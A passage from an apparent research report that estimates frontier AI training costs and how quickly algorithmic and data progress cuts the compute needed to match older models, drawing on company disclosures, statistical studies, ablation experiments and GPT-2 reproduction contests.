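The disclosures make it less likely that OpenAI's low share was peculiar to one rich company in one year. The exact shares are less certain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be at least 12.2%, since the research spending used to calculate that figure still includes the work on them. Z.ai's figure leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share may be a little lower.

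All three shares imply that a company spends between 4 and 10 dollars on research compute for each dollar of final training. Cottier and colleagues had put the compute for a whole project at only 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The two ranges measure different things. A company's research budget also pays for basic research and for models it never releases, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the ratio in operations is lower than the ratio in dollars. Even so, multiplying a published final-run cost by two or three probably underestimates the cost of reaching the frontier. The published cost of training DeepSeek-V3, a little under $6 million, covers only the final run.

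### What a follower can skip

Much of a frontier developer's research spending goes on finding out which ideas work at scale. A follower can learn some of the answers for free. Denain and Wu mention publications and rumours, training on data generated by a frontier model, and studying a model's behaviour for clues to how its developer built it. Even just knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to concentrate. Judging by OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a company that could skip all the exploration and still succeed at its first attempt would need only about a tenth of the leader's research compute.

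Real followers do less well than that, because they still have to get a large training run to work on their own hardware with their own data. If a follower needed the same final run as OpenAI but had MiniMax's ratio of research spending to final training spending, it would pay about 42 cents for each dollar OpenAI paid. At Z.ai's ratio, it would pay 78 cents.

A company that copies successfully should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs, and MiniMax fits that prediction. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, for distillation. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide errors on each. A small company may also have reasons to explore, such as building a product that the leaders do not sell.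 The argument that followers can skip exploration is good, but these accounts can't yet show how much followers save by doing so.

### When a better model used less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest exception to steady growth. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 performed better on many useful tasks, including coding.

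Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training then refines it for particular kinds of work. Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways of scaling up post-training to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. In a round-number example from Epoch AI, a developer that might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from one benchmark to another.

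OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, and that competition pushed it to release something sooner. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run took less.

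This does not change the growth of the largest runs, but it weakens the assumption that they produce the best models. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas the trend for the most compute-intensive models, growth of 5 times a year, would have multiplied it by about 56. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. The baseline selects models by compute, so it can keep rising while the cost of the final run behind the most capable model stays flat or falls. In that case, much of the cost comes from finding the method, which is the expense a follower has the best chance of avoiding.

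Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further growth would then require larger runs again. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. That prediction remains untested because there are no public estimates for the closed models of 2026. Even a disclosed figure might be hard to interpret. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and developers could reasonably disagree about whether to count the large model's compute in the smaller model's total.

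### Spending in late 2026

Total compute spending is now better documented than the cost of any single training run. In November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure had grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annual rate was almost $40 billion. Anthropic's accounts support the latest figure. Financial Express reports that its compute expenses in the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter, or about $39 billion a year.

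OpenAI's total is less certain because it comes from commitments rather than audited accounts. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The investor documents for 2024 implied about $6.8 billion, including the cost of serving users, so spending would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year to meet the commitment.

Both companies' total bills have therefore grown faster than the baseline's 2.4, but the totals include the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude. The latter share may have been lower in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity to meet demand, according to Hindustan Times.

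By a rough estimate from these figures, Anthropic could afford a $1 billion final training run. If two-thirds of its $40 billion a year went on research and training, and a tenth of that on final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, it would be spending about $2.7 billion a year on final runs. This estimate uses a ratio from another company two years earlier, and a developer that can afford a larger run may choose a smaller one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

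## Statistical estimates of the falling cost of matching older models

No company publishes what its old models would cost to train with current methods. Chip prices show how much of the fall in cost comes from hardware. Software progress accounts for more of the fall but has no listed price, so researchers have to infer it from the training compute, release date and measured capability of each model that developers release. Training compute is usually the hardest of these to find.

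### Two methods applied to six invented models

Researchers use two methods to estimate a yearly factor, and one small set of invented models can show how each one works. Compute is in arbitrary units.

| Model | Year | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-small | 2023 | 10 | 30 |
| A-large | 2023 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 2024 | 1,000 | 55 |
| C | 2024 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 2025 | 10,000 | 70 |
| E | 2025 | 1 | 40 |

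One method fixes a level of capability, here a score of 40, and tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach it. That was 100 units in 2023 (A-large), 20 in 2024 (C) and 1 in 2025 (E). A straight line fitted to these points on a logarithmic scale shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 10 a year.

The other method fits an equation that relates capability to compute and date. A common version is

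C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. A-small and A-large share a training recipe and differ only in compute. Ten times the compute raised the score by 10 points, which gives k. The leading models of the three years were A-large, B and D. Each used ten times the compute of the one before, which should have added 10 points, but the scores rose by 15. Better software must have supplied the other 5 points a year. Since 10 points are worth a tenfold increase in compute, 5 points are worth 10^(5/10), or a factor of about 3.2 a year.

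Both calculations are correct, although one answer is three times the other. The line shows how quickly developers cut the cost of matching an old score, while the equation measures how much software contributed to the leading models. Both answers are also sensitive to their inputs. Without model E, the line gives a factor of 5. If ten times the compute were worth 7 points instead of 10, software would account for 8 points a year, and the equation would give 10^(8/7), or about 14.

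### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The most widely cited estimate describes a period that ended in 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Their measure of capability was the loss, a model's error in predicting the next token of standard test texts. They started from a scaling law in which the loss L falls as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training data (D), and then let both become more effective with time:

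L = A ÷ (N × e^(nt))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(dt))^β

Here t is time in years, n and d are the yearly rates at which software makes parameters (N) and data (D) more effective, and the other letters are constants. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the total rate of software progress is n + d. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which later writers usually round to 3.

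This estimate covers only pre-training, so it excludes the gains that developers now make in post-training. It also needs some care within its own period, because extrapolating the rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold saving, but Ho and colleagues found no saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

More recent work has to deal with benchmarks becoming too easy, often within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Models that had taken several benchmarks linked the easy ones to the hard ones, much as students who sit two exams make it possible to compare the exams. The researchers related capability C to training compute F with the equation C = k log F + b, using natural logarithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share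 a recipe. The average k was 0.168, and better software raised the capability of frontier models by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

The result depends heavily on k, and estimates of k differ between model families. Llama 2 implies a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Estimating k from all the models together gives only 2.7 to 3.5 a year, but this is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the fit attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from software. A regression on both compute and date gives a factor of 20 a year.

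In the same study, Ho and colleagues also fitted lines at fixed levels of capability. The results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×, and they considered them less reliable than their main estimate. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the line method deserves more trust, since the main estimate takes k from only twelve models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports his own version, which covers models from 2023 to 2025. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, the company Artificial Analysis's average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line at each of twelve levels. The median slope was 16× a year, and a mean using his own weights was close to 60×. He forecast 20× for the following year.

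The Epoch AI newsletter essay reviewed this literature in 2026. Its best guess, a factor of 10 a year, covers all training compute, including post-training, and is a judgement rather than the result of a single calculation.

| Source | Evidence | Central factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95% interval) |
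| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models up to 2025, without distilled models | 6 | 1 to 50 (across Llama families) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI essay, 2026 | Review of earlier estimates | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

### Why the estimates differ

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached, from frontier progress, the contribution of better software to new levels of capability. Catch-up can be faster because followers can use shortcuts such as distillation. The main estimate in the 2025 paper excludes distilled models because the paper is about what a final training run achieves at the frontier. Scher includes them because followers will use whatever models exist, which is the better choice for estimating the cost of matching an older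 model. The choice made little difference in the 2025 paper, where adding distilled models changed the estimate from 6 to 5.

Catch-up also looks faster when the first model to reach a level used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45 on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that level about a week later with far less estimated compute, but software had not become several times more efficient in that week. One critic of Scher's estimate argued that catching up with Grok or Llama should be counted separately from catching up with the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, because a combined rate describes neither. The critic also suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that their original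 claim had been wrong.

The weighted mean is still much less robust than the median. At a score of 45, the fitted line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year, and Scher gave this level a weight of 8 out of 68. Removing that level while keeping the other weights the same lowers the weighted mean from 57 to about 25, so most of the gap between "16" and "60" comes from a line fitted to six points. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI's essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the compute, which is equivalent to an annual factor of 5¹², or over 200 million.

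Missing data also affect the slopes. GPT-4 was the first model in Scher's dataset to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from before 2023 lacked either a score or a compute estimate. A model trained with less compute had almost certainly passed the lowest of these levels earlier, so those lines start too high and fall too steeply. The median also depends on which compute estimates are included. It is 13 a year using only those in which Epoch AI has most confidence, and 70 using all of them.

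Even with perfect data, the estimate would depend on the level of capability chosen. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) cites an example from image recognition in which the halving time varied tenfold with the accuracy chosen. Fitting an equation avoids this choice by averaging over levels, but it takes a lot of data and requires assuming a particular form of scaling law. The usual forms also assume that software saves the same share of compute at every scale, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the standard model misspecified for that reason.

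Scher and his critic disagreed about method but made similar forecasts. For the year from September 2025, Scher expected the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model to fall by a factor of 20. His critic expected a factor of about 13 and agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up.

### Laboratories with better and worse software

The 2024 equation falsely assumes that software quality depends only on the date, as if every laboratory used equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows why this could distort the result. Laboratories know roughly how good their methods are when they decide how large a model to train and how much data to use. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the effect of better software to data and underestimates progress. If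 those with worse methods compensate by using more data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ in the simulation, so these figures are only illustrations.

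Some evidence suggests that the real error makes progress look too fast. The exponent β measures how strongly the loss responds to more data. Experiments that keep the software fixed put it at about 0.37, but the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. This error applies to the continuous growth rate, which is 0.99 for a factor of 2.7 a year. If that whole rate were overstated ninefold, the true rate would be 0.11 and the yearly factor only about 1.1, so better software would do very little to help anyone match an older model.

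The Epoch AI essay, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But Whitfill presents the ninefold figure as a first pass and accepts that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset.

In a later study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated a separate level of efficiency for each major developer, along with the effects of compute and date. The results confirmed Whitfill's premise. Some developers got up to 61 times more out of their compute than small developers did, and even within one company the efficiency of individual models varied by a factor of about 40.

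Progress shared by all developers still reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly a factor of 3.5 a year. That is well above 1.1, but the whole gain came between the first and second periods, so a steady rate describes the data poorly. The study also cannot rule out the bias completely, because a company's efficiency can change over time and the companies still chose their compute knowing how good their methods were.

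In the same data, the models that needed the least compute improved faster. The minimum compute any major developer needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Spread over the sample's two and a half years, these falls are about 5-fold and 36-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues attribute the 50-fold fall about equally to shared progress and to methods specific to individual companies. A developer that cannot copy those methods is unlikely to match the lowest compute on record.

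### Checking against GPT-3

Comparing models from one company avoids differences between laboratories. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 was in 2020. It scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The Epoch AI essay uses OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement without better software, and gets a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Over five years, that means older training methods would have needed about 30 to 3,000 times as much compute.

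This comparison covers only one pair of models and one test, but it is hard to reconcile with a factor of 1.1, which would mean less than a twofold saving. It could even understate software progress, because the software behind OpenAI's earlier models also improved as the models grew, so some of that improvement is probably counted as an effect of compute. It could also overstate the saving, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and its developer knew the test well.

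### Training for the test

Developers who tune their models to benchmarks also make software progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues tested for this in their 2025 data by comparing benchmarks on which leading laboratories had publicly reported results with the other benchmarks. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of frontier progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

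That is some reassurance, but a small error in capability becomes a large one in compute. At the paper's average k, 0.12 units correspond to a factor of e^(0.12 ÷ 0.168), or about 2, in compute. If the whole advantage had appeared within a single year, it would have turned a true factor of 3 into an apparent factor of 6. Developers more likely built it up over several years, which would make the effect on the yearly rate much smaller. Publicly reporting a result is also only a rough sign that a laboratory trained for the test. The essay's author thinks the problem should make readers slightly more sceptical of fast estimates. That seems about right for broad averages, but estimates from a single benchmark call for more scepticism.

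### When the cost moves from training to use

Reasoning models create a different difficulty because they use more compute per answer. A developer can therefore match an older model with a smaller training run but leave users with higher running costs. Scher gives the example of Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and beat it on benchmarks. But the newer model costs more to use, because it produces many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token.

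Scher does not think this matters much for catastrophic misuse. He cites research in which an AI system produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which is trivial for most attackers. His critic replied that today's models are not yet catastrophically dangerous at such prices, and that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks models can usefully do. Both points are reasonable, since a group that needs to succeed only once can tolerate a price per answer that a company serving millions of customers could not.

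The arrival of reasoning models also makes recent trends look steeper. It brought a roughly tenfold reduction in training compute that can happen only once. Over a two-year series, a single tenfold reduction multiplies the yearly factor by about 3.2, enough to turn an underlying rate of 5 into 16. Developers may find other improvements as large, but extrapolating a trend fitted across late 2024 means assuming that they will keep doing so. Mertens and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding reasoning models, so their rates omit part of recent progress.

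### Choosing a range

Recent papers cite quite different estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, including the 2024 rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports the factor of 6 and advises readers to look for newer estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, quotes a range of 3 to 60.

A sensible central estimate is that the compute a follower needs to match a model one or two years old falls by a factor of 10 a year, with 3 as a low alternative and 20 as a high one. This assumes that the follower can use published methods, good data and the outputs of stronger models. The estimate of 3 leaves out most post-training, and the case for 60 depends too much on a few steep trend lines. Over two years, the compute needed falls 9-fold at the low estimate, 100-fold at the central one and 400-fold at the high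 one.

A developer without access to stronger models or specialised data should plan on a figure closer to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay whose author disclaims expertise in the subject, argues that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have produced a total saving of less than tenfold, or only about 30% a year. That estimate excludes the Transformer, the design on which nearly all current language models are based. The essay attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and distillation, which such a developer would largely lack.

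A government estimating how soon a small group could train a dangerous model has more reason to consider the faster estimates of the cost decline, because underestimating the rate would leave it too little time to prepare. It could use a 50-fold annual decline as a stress test for the next year. The choice of rate matters much less for estimating the lag of a well-financed rival, as in the earlier worked example.

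None of these factors can safely be compounded over many years. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. The Epoch AI essay gives tenfold as its best guess, but calls the million-fold gain hard to believe given how similar the two models' designs are.

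## Controlled experiments and repeat training runs

Public data on released models cannot show why training became more efficient, because the models differ in method, data and size. To help identify the causes, researchers run controlled experiments, in which they train models that differ in one respect and compare the compute each needs to reach the same result. In a repeat run, they choose a target, such as GPT-2's score on a set of tests, and use every available improvement to reach it cheaply, which gives an actual cost. Most work of both kinds has used very small models, and this affects the findings.

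### Removing improvements from a small model

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving in compute that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and replaced one component at a time with an older one. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to bring its loss down to 5.3, the lowest level every version could reach.

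Most of the newer components saved little. A newer way of encoding each token's position saved a factor of 1.44, and a modern optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, saved a factor of 1.67. The schedule chosen for the size of those adjustments made a difference of less than 5%. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the network's internal values before each block instead of after it.

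The components also saved less compute together than their individual savings implied. If those savings multiplied, reverting four components at once should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but the actual increase was only a factor of 1.33. Reverting to an LSTM, the design that most language models used before the Transformer, should have raised it by a factor of 21.7 but raised it by a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse inside a modern network than in the network designed around it, so reverting components one at a time exaggerates the value of the newer ones.

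Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other research. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might save a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens a factor of 1.6. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a total of about 76. The earlier estimate is about 290 times as large.

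### How the saving grows with the size of the run

Most of the gap may come from measuring the savings in runs that are too small. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could remove. The Transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Setting the two curves equal shows that this ratio grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the ratio by about 2.4. Reverting the four newer components barely changed the exponent,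 which suggests that they save about the same share of compute at every size.

The second scale-dependent improvement is a better way of dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into more parameters. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect from the Chinchilla scaling law instead of training models to measure it. Their formula gives a 3.7-fold saving in compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about an 18-fold saving at 10²⁴ FLOP.

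They then extended all the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (rebalancing) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The factors multiply, so each factor's share has to be calculated in logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes account for (ln 352 + ln 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360, or 88%. Removing them would leave a saving of a factor of 2.6, not 12% of the original saving.

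A 3,360-fold saving over eleven years is a factor of about 2.1 a year, compared with 2.5 if all of the 22,000-fold saving were real. The 6.5-fold difference could come from better data, many small improvements that nobody tested, or errors in the extrapolation.

Those errors could be large. The biggest Transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The extrapolation therefore covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curve still matching the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two large changes dominate throughout that range, so the conclusion that scale matters is much more robust than the 3,360-fold estimate.

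Better tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow their gap with Transformers. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. The project also had little compute. Its final experiments took three days on eight of Nvidia's older V100 chips.

### What this means for a developer with a small budget

Better methods since 2012 have benefited large companies far more than students, according to estimates by Gundlach and colleagues. These methods raised the effective compute of a 10¹⁶ FLOP run by a factor of about 20, less than the 32 the researchers allow for cheaper hardware over a decade. For a run at 2023's frontier scale, the factor was 3,360. The gap in effective compute between the two runs therefore grew by a factor of nearly 170.

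But 10¹⁶ FLOP is far below what even a poor organisation can afford today. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $1 million buys roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the scale at which the extrapolated saving reaches 3,360. The million-dollar developer in the earlier example would get nearly all the benefit of Transformers and better-balanced data. It would fall behind a frontier developer only on improvements whose savings keep growing at larger scales.

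A developer matching a 2023 model in 2026 gains nothing from the one-time switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because the original developer had already made it. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters, using a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it saves only a constant factor of 2 over ordinary modern Transformers, so the yearly progress is zero. Their experiments help explain the large historical estimate, but they don't measure how fast the cost of matching a recent model falls.

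It is less certain whether newer improvements favour large runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving from mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute, but their estimates differ, with one putting it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰. The same essay suggests that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, may work badly below a certain scale, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, similarly argues that reinforcement learning became practical because the starting models were stronger, but attributes that strength largely to better data. Nobody has measured how the saving from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

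A developer with little compute may also find it harder to discover such improvements. A method that saves a great deal in a large run can look unremarkable in a small one, so only organisations that can afford large tests will recognise its value. Once someone publishes the result, others can copy it without running those tests, so scale-dependence helps the leaders most when they keep their methods secret.

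*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, uses a deliberately extreme formula to show what this could do to developers with different budgets:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose one developer has 10 units of compute, another has 100, and A rises from 10 to 100. The smaller developer's capability stays at 100, while the larger one's rises from 1,000 to 10,000. The formula shows how the same discovery could add nothing to one developer's capability and a great deal to another's, though no one believes real progress is this one-sided.

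The same paper gives a reason the bias might not last. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because the companies paying them were making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as some academic laboratories already do. So would automated researchers working with a fixed amount of compute, or a country cut off from new chips.

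The paper summarises the experiments as showing gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier, though the current version of the experiments gives 2.1 for the frontier. A single rate therefore overstates the gains for someone training very small models. It may also somewhat overstate them for a million-dollar developer, but the evidence does not show by how much.

### Better data may favour smaller runs

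Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, though data may account for much of the recent progress. Patel and Han (2026) tested its effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on the different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that its makers filtered with a trained classifier.

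Losses are hard to compare between models trained on different data, so Patel and Han judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year (1.49 to 1.65 within one standard deviation). Over six years that is a factor of about 15, well below the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate reductions.

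These results depend on which recipes and data collections represent each year. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks reward ordinary English prose. A programming test might have ranked them differently. The results may also understate the value of recipes. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design aims to keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

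Filtering may help small runs more than large ones. A small model has little capacity, and poor text wastes much of it. A large model can absorb more, and aggressive filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study claiming that, with enough compute, not filtering at all is best. If that holds generally, progress in data partly offsets the advantage large runs get from progress in architecture.

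Filtering a fixed archive can also improve training data only up to a point, and most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise describes filtering as an apparently one-time gain, but predicts that developers will find it easier to expand the supply of data for post-training. Small developers may have trouble doing the same if that data is expensive or private.

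### What it costs to train GPT-2 again

Matching GPT-2 is the best-documented case of a fixed capability becoming cheaper to reach. Former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, an open-source project for training small chatbots, with a public contest to match GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Entrants have to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 evaluations, using one machine with eight H100s. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists that score as 0.256525. GPT-2's original training run in 2019 used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 an hour each, which cost about $43,000.

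| Run | Hardware | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| nanochat at its launch | 8 H100s | 12 hours | $290 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| nanochat, March 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.65 hours | $40 |

*The second and fourth costs assume a rental price of $24 an hour for the machine.*

The launch figure comes from Willison's *nanochat*. The January figure comes from Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), and implies that the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The last row is less reliable because it comes from a software vendor's blog post, Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*. If it is right, the cost has fallen more than 1,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year.

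Cheaper hardware accounts for part of this. Karpathy, in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, attributes the gain to better chips, more efficient code, a better optimizer and better data. If hardware price-performance improved by a factor of 1.41 a year, software contributed a further factor of about 1.8 to 1.9 a year. That is a little above Patel and Han's 1.57 and well below the 3 to 20 in the statistical estimates. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of its fall in cost comes from the switch to Transformers, the largest source of gains over the longer history.

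The GPT-2 rate could still be too low. Karpathy thinks further improvements are possible, and a hobbyist contest attracts far less effort than a commercial model. In early March 2026, switching the training data to Nvidia's ClimbMix collection alone cut the record from 2.76 to 2.02 hours on the same hardware.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss between 2019 and 2026. It attributes the whole fall to algorithms but does not specify the hardware. Karpathy's similar figure, a 600-fold fall in cost, includes the effect of better chips, so the 700-fold figure is a weak basis for estimating the rate of software progress.

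The price of a repeat run also leaves out the work of finding the improvements. Many of the improvements in nanochat came from a related contest to speed up NanoGPT, another of Karpathy's small training programs. The research organisation METR estimated from interviews with contributors that each 1% speed-up there cost about $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 70 successive improvements and cost around $175,000. AI agents found some early gains cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Because the code is public, the next person can train GPT-2 for about $40 without paying for any of this work.

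### Repeats of larger models

The evidence for larger models is less exact. Mosaic's 2022 claim to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price is plausible on a rough calculation. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a smaller model trained on more data could have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. Chip price-performance roughly doubled over the two years, so together these would cut the price about sixfold. Other improvements would need to cut it only by a further factor of 1.7. But a vendor's claim is much weaker evidence than a public contest with a fixed target.

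Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4 gives a looser check on how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls. DeepSeek-V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and generally scores higher than the original version on standard benchmarks. At rental prices, its final run cost a little under $6 million, while GPT-4's would have cost about $80 million. The cost therefore fell by a factor of at least 13, or about 4.4 a year. Without the effect of cheaper hardware, software improvements account for a factor of roughly 3 a year.

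This is faster than the rate for GPT-2, as one would expect if software saved more in larger runs. But DeepSeek was building a commercial product, not trying to reproduce GPT-4, and it had far more researchers than nanochat. DeepSeek published the model's parameters but not its training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the run to check its cost.

### What distillation saves

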